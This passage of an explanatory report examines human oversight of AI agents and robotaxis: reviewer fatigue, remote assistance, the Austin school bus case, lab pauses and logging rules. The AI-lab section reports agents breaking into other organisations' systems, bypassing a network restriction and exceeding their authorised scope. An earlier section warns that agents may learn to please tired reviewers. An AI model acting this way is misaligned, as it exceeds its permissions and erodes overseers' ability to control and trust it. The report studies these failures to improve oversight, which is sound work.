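People who are unsure what the automation is doing may also not intervene at all. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors couldn't tell how their actions would interfere with the system's automatic corrections and often left problems to grow.

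### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems reinforce one another when people use AI agents. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. The user also loses the skills needed to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. If developers then train the agent on the user's approvals, it may learn to produce whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

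The first part of this argument has the most evidence, including the tester study. The evidence for the loss of skill comes partly from users' own reports and from research on chatbots, such as a study that measured the brain activity of people who wrote essays with them. The training loop is a plausible risk that Mitchell and colleagues infer from other findings on how models learn to please their users, but they don't measure it in agents.

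Their remedies fall into several groups:

- Slowing the decision down: the reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what would change her mind.
- Choosing what to ask: the agent works freely within set limits, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the person reviews related actions together as one batch.
- Testing the reviewer: the company plants known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output and checks whether she catches them.
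- Protecting her abilities: she takes breaks, rotates between tasks and regularly does the work without AI.
- Removing bad incentives: nobody approves output that they benefit from, and nobody has a target for the amount they approve.

Anthropic's tester study was in effect a canary test. If reviewers missed planted commands as often as the testers did, a company that sent them on a break after each miss would send away 86% of them on every test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

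Many designers of exception-based control would reply that people lose attention because they get too many trivial prompts, and that fewer, better-chosen exceptions would keep them alert. Anthropic's February study takes this view, concluding that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since one group of their remedies concerns the choice of question. But human-factors research gives reasons for doubt. Olson notes that people perform poorly when workload is very low as well as very high, and Dekker and Woods point to findings that effective supervisors actively look for information instead of just waiting for reports.

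The data on Claude Code partly support the idea that people review more carefully when they are asked less often. Users push back on plans, which are few and important, far more than on commands, and testers caught more dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. But if fewer prompts kept people only as alert as they were at the start of a session, they would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. Taobao's results suggest that choosing the right exceptions matters more than reducing the number of prompts. When the program called in a worker because the request was beyond the agent, the customer was as satisfied as if a person had handled everything.

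Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial, published in October, that tests people on a few important decisions. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which involved choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The trial randomised which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

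If each choice had two options, an analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. An 86% match is then consistent with analysts following the agent in 72% of cases and agreeing with it by chance in half of the rest. With more options, the share that followed the agent would be higher. Following a reasonable suggestion is not a mistake in the way approving a dangerous command is. But these were experts making the kind of decision that designers want to reserve for people, and they still followed the agent's preference in most cases. Having analysts record a decision before they see the agent's view, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would address this directly, whereas reducing the number of decisions would not.

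None of these studies varied the number or choice of prompts while holding everything else constant. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same dangerous commands in the work of two groups of developers, one that sees every prompt and one that sees only a selected few, and comparing how many each group catches.

Auto mode hands the decision back to the user after repeated blocks, so it already depends on how carefully people review these prompts. In the tester study, people approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked. If users treat prompts after repeated blocks like any others, most dangerous commands that reach them this way will run. They may look more closely because they know the reviewer has objected, but the testers never saw such a prompt.

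## Case reports: robotaxis and AI laboratories

The dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved never ran, but when a remote worker answers a question from a robotaxi, the car uses the answer on a public road. Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance, and the fullest public account of it comes from letters to US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions to seven companies that run driverless vehicles, and all seven replied by the end of March. They described the design of their systems in some detail but gave much less information about how well the systems work.

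### How a robotaxi gets help

At Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, nobody watches the cars in order to step in. The car's software decides when to ask. Waymo's letter to Markey and an earlier explanation, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), describe the exchange:

1. The software meets an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones that could close either of two lanes. It sends a question and keeps making its own driving decisions, which may mean slowing down or stopping.
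2. A dispatch system passes the question to a free worker with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The worker looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can also rewind the video.
4. The worker answers the question, tells the car which lane to use or proposes a path.
5. The software compares this input with the current sensor data and then uses, delays or rejects it. The worker moves on to the next request, which may come from any car.

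In a video that Waymo cites, a worker proposed a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up, the worker proposed a way back into traffic, and the car followed it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are always busy. So people are involved in only a small part of the driving time, though that part may include the hardest decisions.

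The median one-way delay in the connection is about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for workers abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds because the worker has to look at the scene and respond, so an extra tenth of a second matters little, though it would matter a great deal if the worker were steering.

Waymo also wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a worker answers. The customer-service agent in the refund case stops and waits for its supervisor, whereas a Waymo car usually works out the answer in the meantime. This keeps traffic moving, but it means that the cars use workers' answers only in the minority of cases that the software could not settle alone, where it also has the least evidence of its own for checking those answers.

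### What Waymo withheld

Markey had asked how often cars request help and how often the human input changes the car's plan. He also asked for descriptions of every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part, and copies of internal policies, including the number of vehicles per worker. Waymo declined, arguing that the information would help competitors and that disclosing its incidents and procedures could endanger national security. It did write that requests per mile have fallen substantially.

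Waymo withheld the number of cars per worker, but its published figures of 3,000 cars and 70 workers imply an average of roughly 43. That average covers the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair. Waymo's published information doesn't allow an estimate of how often workers give wrong answers or how often the software rejects their answers.

Most of the other companies were no more open about incidents. Motional was the only one of the seven to answer the question directly, writing that remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report on the replies, argues that companies' reliance on remote workers raises questions about how autonomous the vehicles are. Markey (2026) then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety,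 to investigate.

### How the companies differ

All seven companies keep the software in charge of ordinary driving, but they give remote workers different powers:

| Company | What a remote worker can do | What happens before the vehicle acts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer a question, indicate a lane or propose a path | The software compares the input with current sensor data and may reject it |
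| Motional | Approve the car's own plan or suggest another path | The software checks the surroundings at the moment of the manoeuvre |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The software decides whether and how to follow the guidance |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a choice outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | The software may reject, adjust or delay it, and the system blocks expired commands |
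| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it | For direct control, the system first checks the connection and the car's condition |

A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends a worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The worker judges a specific manoeuvre and can see what the car will do if they approve it. A Waymo car often sends a factual question instead, such as which lane the cones close. This is quicker to answer, but the worker has to work out what the car will do with the answer.

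Motional also reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Because these figures are shares, the number of such requests could have fallen by a smaller proportion if other kinds of request became more common.

Zoox addressed stale state most directly. It wrote that its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if the worker is looking at outdated video. When its workers get too busy, Zoox also takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

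Tesla is the exception in letting remote workers drive its cars, though only after all other options have failed and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Tesla wrote in one place that workers can take over at 2 miles per hour or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. The company listed conditions for taking control but none for returning it to the car, although a car that a person has just moved must work out its new position and surroundings before it drives on.

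Most of these checks protect against advice that has become outdated or would cause a collision, but they offer much less protection against an answer that was wrong from the start.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate companies, reconstructed such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026).

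At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop.

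Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

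Much of the political concern about remote assistance has focused on distance and on workers in the Philippines. This worker was in the United States, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and a faster connection would not have prevented the wrong answer.

The NTSB gives no reason for the "No". The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that it was not loading. The question was also ambiguous, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Unlike a Motional car's request, the question didn't name a manoeuvre for the worker to approve. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts when the automation did more than they expected, and a worker who thinks of the task as labelling an image could make a similar mistake.

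### Which check could have stopped the car

Waymo says it designed the software to refuse unsafe path suggestions. That check probably detects hazards such as a cyclist about to enter the path, and the lane past the bus may have been clear. The danger was a child who might step into it later, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when they see nobody. A manoeuvre can therefore pass a check for obstacles even though it breaks the traffic rules.

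Another possible check is to combine the answer with the software's own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is loading children at 50%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to 5%. If the software had started at 95%, it would fall only to 50%. Because waiting takes a minute and a mistake could kill a child, a company might let a car pass only if the chance is below 1%. One "No" would then be enough only if the software had started at about 16% or lower. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single answer that is usually right can still not be enough evidence to let a car pass.

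Several simpler safeguards would work in the same direction:

- Two separate questions. If the software is confident that the vehicle is a school bus and the worker answers that it isn't, the contradiction is a reason to stay put.
- A second opinion before the car moves. With the figures above, two independent "No" answers would reduce a 50% chance to about 0.3%. Two workers who watch the same unclear video are not independent, however, so the real gain would be smaller.
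- A one-way rule, under which a worker's answer can make the car stop but can't make it pass while its own sensors detect flashing red lights or a stop arm. This resembles the hard denials in Claude Code, which a user's approval can't lift.
- Waiting for a change in the scene. The car stays until the bus folds its arms or drives away, whatever the worker says.

The one-way rule looks the most attractive, but it depends on what the software could detect. The car sent a query about whether the signals were active, which suggests that the software was uncertain, and the NTSB hasn't reported what the software had detected. If it never recognised the lights, the rule would have had no effect. Continuing to look would have helped in that case, because the arms were still out when the car went past, and a car usually gets a better view as it moves closer.

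Waiting requires the least from the software, but a waiting car can block others. During a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car stopped sideways in the road midway through a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. He took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and move the car, and the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

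The officer had to do this because Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars. Their closest equivalent is a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. In February Waymo wrote that nobody had ever used it outside training. Tesla's remote workers could in principle have moved such a car. Remote driving has its own risk, because it depends on the network connection in a way that answering questions does not.

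A human instruction can also be correct when given and later stop applying. In November Waymo recalled its software to improve how cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car lost sight of the officer, it may have kept following an instruction that no longer applied. This case suggests that instructions need an expiry date, in addition to the scepticism about human answers that the school bus case calls for.

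### What investigators have found since

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the remote worker's mistake. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said the update was done, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo announced a recall in December. The January car stopped and then passed the bus after the fix was supposedly in place.

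The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a district spokesperson saying that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that there had been no collisions and that the cars handle school buses better than human drivers do.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend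 on somebody noticing the violation. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders.

The NTSB had not named a probable cause by early September. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which means 2027 at the earliest. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's record with school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo claims the opposite, and neither side has published enough data to settle the question. A fair comparison would require data on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed illegally.

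Of the at least two dozen violations that Austin's district had recorded by early 2026, public accounts attribute only the January one to a wrong remote answer. In the others, the software may have driven on without asking anyone. The January event shows that a wrong answer can get past every check between a remote worker and the road, but it would take many more cases to learn how often this happens, or whether remote workers prevent more violations than they cause.

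### Advice or control?

Waymo states its position in the title of its article, *Advice, not control*. The software always performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking and reacting to traffic from moment to moment. Remote workers supply information that the software may reject, and they can't steer or brake. In 2025 Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days to one of the centres. The auditors concluded that Waymo's practices follow an industry group's guidelines, under which remote assistance covers information and advice but not driving.

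In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman accepts that the workers don't operate the cars by remote control, but argues that they still do part of the driving. A driver has to see that a light is red as well as press the brake, and a worker who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done the seeing. Waymo describes the worker's answer as just one additional input. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one of many inputs to a computer, and we still say the person pressing it is driving.

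He suggests that a Waymo car may drop to a lower level of automation for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. On the industry's scale, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within set limits without a human, while a Level 2 vehicle steers and controls its speed while a human driver constantly supervises. Under this scale, a vehicle can change levels during a trip.

Level 2 does not fit this case well, though, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake at any time. The Austin worker looked at one scene for a few seconds, answered a question and could not brake. This strengthens Koopman's worry in one respect, because the worker's judgement could determine what the car did, but the worker could not then correct the car.

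Koopman's account of the cause fits the Austin facts better than Waymo's. The car stopped, sent a question and waited, and it moved after the "No". It's possible that the software would have driven on anyway, as it usually resolves its own questions, but the most natural reading is that the answer caused the car to move. Waymo is right that control was never formally transferred. But the answer changed the car's information, and on a question this decisive that had much the same effect as a transfer of control.

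Data could help settle the dispute. "Advice" is an accurate description if Waymo's software regularly rejects workers' answers that conflict with its own evidence. But if the software nearly always follows the answer when it has waited for one, the worker is making the decision. Markey asked for a figure close to this, the share of sessions in which human input changes the driving plan, and Waymo treated it as a trade secret.

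The label also has legal consequences. Koopman points out that if remote workers are drivers, companies will have to answer questions about licences, jurisdiction and accountability. Waymo requires its workers in the Philippines to hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, and it trains them on local road rules in the American cities. A team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision. Even so, Koopman thinks the label matters less than whether the car and the remote worker are safe together.

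### Pauses and restarts at AI laboratories

AI laboratories hand back control on a larger scale when they suspend a whole model or training run and later let it act again. OpenAI did this several times in 2026.

In July OpenAI disclosed that it had restored a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for long periods by itself, under added monitoring. OpenAI made the decision and set the condition itself. The monitoring resembles one of the rules for a safe return in the Simplex architecture, where the decision module keeps checking every command after the advanced controller comes back. But engineers can verify the rover's decision module mathematically, and nobody can do that for a monitor that reads a language model's actions.

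The second restart followed a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it resumed that run on 28 August. OpenAI again decided when its precautions were good enough, and a few days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

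On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters reported that OpenAI soon afterwards shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

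The September incident shows that the precautions then in force didn't prevent an agent from getting around a restriction. They may still have limited the damage, since OpenAI detected the breach and stopped the run. The incident doesn't establish that the August restart came too early, because it may have occurred in a different run from the one OpenAI restarted, and a company that monitors its agents more closely will also find more incidents.

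Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity evaluations after its models broke into the systems of three organisations during evaluations with faulty settings. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, and resumed the evaluations in stages. A staged return limits how much can go wrong at once and lets the company stop again after the first stage, but it works only if the early stages are similar enough to the later ones to reveal the same faults. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, but the disclosure date doesn't show whether it happened before or after the new precautions.

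In each of these cases, the company that judged whether it was safe to resume also had an interest in resuming. Its staff know the system best, but outsiders can hardly check their judgement when the condition for resuming is confidence in unspecified safeguards. Koopman raises the same issue about robotaxis, asking what criteria should make a company stand down and whether outsiders should have a say.

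In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy. It can choose when to resume in other states, but in California the regulator must lift the ban first.

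## Intervention records: what is logged and what rules require

To explain a handback, an investigator has to know the question, what the person saw, the answer, what the system received and what it did next. In the Austin case, the NTSB knows the question and the answer.

### What an entry has to hold

An entry in an intervention log is complete if someone who wasn't there can reconstruct the handback from it. For the desk refund that the supervisor cut from 640 to 600 dollars, the entry could look like this, with invented times and numbers:

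| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Tuesday, 10:02: the agent proposed a refund above its 500-dollar limit |
| What the supervisor saw | The customer's message, the 640-dollar order and last week's 40-dollar credit, as of 10:31 |
| Who decided, and when | Supervisor 14, at 10:34 |
| Exact action approved | One payment of 600 dollars to the original card, key R-93, in place of the proposed 640. Reason: earlier credit |
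| State before and after | Before: 40 dollars credited, nothing refunded. After: 40 dollars credited, 600 refunded, confirmed by the payment service at 10:35 |
| Message to the model | "600 dollars paid instead of 640, because the customer already has a 40-dollar credit. Your own limit is still 500. Next step: write to the customer." |
| First actions afterwards | 10:36: looked up the payment. 10:37: wrote to the customer that 600 dollars was on the way. 10:38: closed the case |

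Suppose the customer complains that the agent promised 640 dollars. The email looks the same whatever went wrong, but the entry separates four explanations:

- The message to the model reads only "approved". The harness left out the change, and a developer has to correct the message.
- The message names 600 dollars and the email names 640. The model ignored the message, and the harness could check amounts in outgoing emails.
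- The supervisor approved 640 dollars with the credit on her screen. She missed it.
- The supervisor approved 640 dollars and the credit wasn't on her screen. The shop has to change the screen, and retraining her would fix nothing.

A log with only the decision and its time can't tell these apart.

No single program can fill in the whole entry. The harness has the trigger, the message and the model's next calls, the approval page has what it displayed, and only the payment service has a record of whether money moved. These records need a common identifier, such as the idempotency key, and clocks that agree. If the payment service's clock is three minutes slow, it logs the 10:35 payment at 10:32, apparently before the supervisor approved it.

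The number of later actions to keep is a judgement, but ten is a reasonable start because the models that Zou and colleagues tested rarely adapted later than that. The entry should also show expected actions that didn't happen. An agent that answers the supervisor's question and then forgets to email the customer produces no error. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European draft standard on logging, allows for this by counting an expected change that does not occur as an event.

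### What companies record

Claude Code keeps a list of the actions that its automated reviewer has denied, where the user can read a blocked command. According to Anthropic, a company can also attach a program that receives the exact input of each denial and can store it elsewhere. If the reviewer gave no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action without adding it to the list, so a company that counted denials from the list would miss failed reviews. The conversation contains the blocked call and the agent's later actions. Neither the list nor the conversation requires the user to give a reason for allowing a retry.

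All seven companies that answered Senator Markey wrote that they log remote assistance. At Aurora, recording starts when a specialist opens the assistance tool, and each session carries that specialist's user ID (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility writes every remote proposal into the vehicle's log and creates tickets for reviewing them. The company says it also records workers' screens for whole shifts but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after a session ends. The screen recording probably preserves what the worker saw, at lower quality. Waymo logs every interaction between a worker and a car in its own databases and audits them regularly.

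| Field | Claude Code | May Mobility | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The blocked command and usually the rule it matched | Not stated | Not stated | Probably, since the car starts the exchange |
| What the person saw | Not stated | Screen recording | Probably, in the session recording | Not stated |
| Who decided | Not stated | Probably, since the company tracks each worker's performance | Yes, by user identification | Probably, since each worker has an account |
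| The decision | A retry appears as a message to the model | Yes, in the vehicle log | Probably, in the session recording | Yes |
| What the system did next | In the conversation | Probably, in the vehicle log | Not stated | Sensor logs, after a crash or safety incident |

A company may have data marked "Not stated", because Markey asked how companies log, audit and review remote assistance, not what each record contains. The companies described their own practice, and outsiders have checked little of it. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo covered training, daily practice and whether the work counts as remote assistance, but Waymo's letter doesn't mention a test of whether the logs are enough to reconstruct an event.

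Aurora's protocols require a safety analysis if a crash happens while a remote session is active, but advice given in a session can still affect the truck after the session closes. Suppose a specialist suggests a way around a closure and closes the session when the truck accepts. Half a minute later, the truck hits something. Aurora would presumably investigate the crash anyway, but this rule wouldn't require the investigation to cover the specialist's advice. A safer rule would also apply for a fixed time or distance after each session.

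Companies also review only some of what they record. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo coaches its workers on sampled events. Sampling works for common mistakes but seldom finds rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 worker answers are wrong and reviewers check 200 at random, the chance that they see even one wrong answer is about 18%. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that workers could have handled better and rebuilds them as training simulations. Searching finds more mistakes than random sampling if it picks out the right cases. Reviewers can better find wrong answers that look ordinary by starting from outcomes such as citations, complaints or sudden stops.

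### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

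*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. These duties probably don't cover the shop's refund agent, but they would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the verifiers'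 decision or what they saw when they made it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share consequential work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and failed repairs. It proposes a format that records each transfer of authority, each exercise of human oversight, each repair, and who owned the final decision. This format is much closer to the refund entry. But Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to a system's purpose, which also supports a narrower reading.

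CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If a recruiter corrected an applicant's file and an agent then wrote to the applicant as if the correction had never been made, the agent could still pass that test, because writing to applicants is its intended purpose.

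Three other articles complete the picture:

- Article 14 covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no condition for starting again after a stop.
- Article 19 obliges providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
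- Article 26 places the same minimum on organisations that use the system. They must also assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. It doesn't prescribe how they should resume.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. An applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected in January may learn the reason in September, after the log has been deleted. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would have companies keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

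### Standards and the car recorder

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, most of them unfinished. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging. The draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) went to a vote that closed in February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the draft had reached the final-draft stage by June, while CEN's standard, which builds on it, was still open for comment. Smith explains that the international text supplies the technical content and the European one links it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

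The ISO/IEC draft names ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as triggers for logging, and gives a user's override as an example of an event. It also requires logs to connect related events where feasible and necessary to manage risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps as items that an error entry should include. Recovery steps come close to describing a return of control, but they concern errors, and a supervisor's change from 640 dollars to 600 may not be logged as an error.

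ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, provides the clearest vocabulary for the return of control, and the logging draft adopts its definitions. A controller is an authorised person or other external agent who exercises control through control points, such as a switch or an approval button. Engagement is the process of taking over control points, and disengagement is the process of releasing them. Together they make up a transfer of control, which can happen without the controller doing anything.

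In the refund case, the supervisor would engage control when she opens the request, exercise it when she changes the amount, and disengage when she submits her answer. Recording a separate time for each step would show whether the agent resumed before she had finished. Engagement can also include a confirmation that control has passed, which the pilots at Nagoya lacked. The definitions describe who has control, but not what information the system has when control returns to it.

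Cars have the most specific rule. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It requires a recorder that stores the time whenever the system switches on or off, and the reason for each switch-off, such as the driver turning the wheel. The recorder also stores each request for the driver to take over. An investigator can therefore establish who was driving at the moment of a crash, including just after the driver gave control back. The recorder wouldn't have captured the decisive step in Austin, because there was no switch between driver and automation.

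| Rule | Status | The intervention | The return of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Names of verifiers, for remote biometric identification | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Power to override and stop | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Same dates | At least six months of logs; duty to suspend a risky system | Not mentioned |
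| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Defined as engagement of control | Defined as disengagement of control |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | A trigger for logging | Recovery steps after an error |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force for automated lane keeping | Time and reason of each switch to the driver | Time of each switch to the automation |

### A valid approval with a wrong effect

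A company can follow all these rules and still send a customer the wrong amount without any sign of it in the log. When 16 processes used one approval in Khan's tests, the number of approvals was correct even though the number of actions was wrong. The shop can look for such cases by comparing its approvals with the payment service's records every night, checking that each approval matches one payment of the same amount to the same card. This would reveal duplicate payments and refunds that a supervisor approved but nobody paid.

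The "after" state in the comparison needs to come from the payment service, because the harness's own records can miss a payment, as in the sofa example. The company should also send log entries to a store that the agent can't write to, because a coding agent can often edit files on the machine it works on.

Matching approvals to payments doesn't catch a mistake in the approval. If the supervisor overlooks the 40-dollar credit and approves 640 dollars, the service pays 640 and the records agree. The error shows up only in a check on the result, such as whether a customer got back more than they paid. Here the credit and the payment would total 680 dollars for a 640-dollar desk.

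Some mistakes can't be checked this way because the relevant fact isn't in any database. A log of the wrong answer in Austin could record that a qualified worker replied promptly and that the car acted on the reply. Evidence that the answer was wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as the cameras on the school buses.

### Privacy and storage

The record fields that best explain an intervention are also the most intrusive. A copy of the supervisor's screen contains the customer's address, complaint and purchases, and shows how long the supervisor took and what she overlooked. May Mobility uses its records to counsel individual workers and, if problems persist, to dismiss them. Waymo suspends a worker's certification immediately after a mistake, until the worker completes further training. Workers who know this may choose the answer that is easiest to defend, even when it isn't the best one.

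Storage is the smaller problem with screen recordings. At 1 megabit per second, an hour of recording takes up 0.45 gigabytes. With 70 workers on duty around the clock, Waymo would produce about 5 terabytes a week, or 138 terabytes in six months, which a company of its size can afford to store. A car's raw sensor data is far larger. The ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging itself adds complexity and can slow an AI system down. It would have companies document what the system does if the log runs out of memory. For the refund agent, the safe choice is to hold the payment until the harness can write the log entry.

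Privacy rules are in tension with the field that names the decision-maker. The draft provides for de-identification, which removes the link between data and a person, but an investigator has to be able to identify the supervisor. A code such as "Supervisor 14" is a compromise if the list matching codes to names is kept separately and few people can open it.

A company can also keep different parts of the record for different periods. The short entry takes up almost no space and could be kept for years, while the screen recording could be deleted after 30 days unless someone reports a problem. Tesla similarly limits access to its vehicle data to cases where there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires it. But a bad handback may not trigger an alarm, and if the customer complains on day 40, the recording will already have been deleted. If the shop stored the version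 numbers of the records shown on the supervisor's screen, it could rebuild most of the page later without keeping another copy of the customer's data.

Browser takeovers are the hardest case to log. A full record would include passwords and card numbers, while keeping no record, as with Operator, leaves a gap in the part of the session the agent knows least about. The harness could record the results but not the keystrokes, for example that the user logged in, bought two tickets and chose the 14:10 train. The agent also needs these facts to resume correctly.
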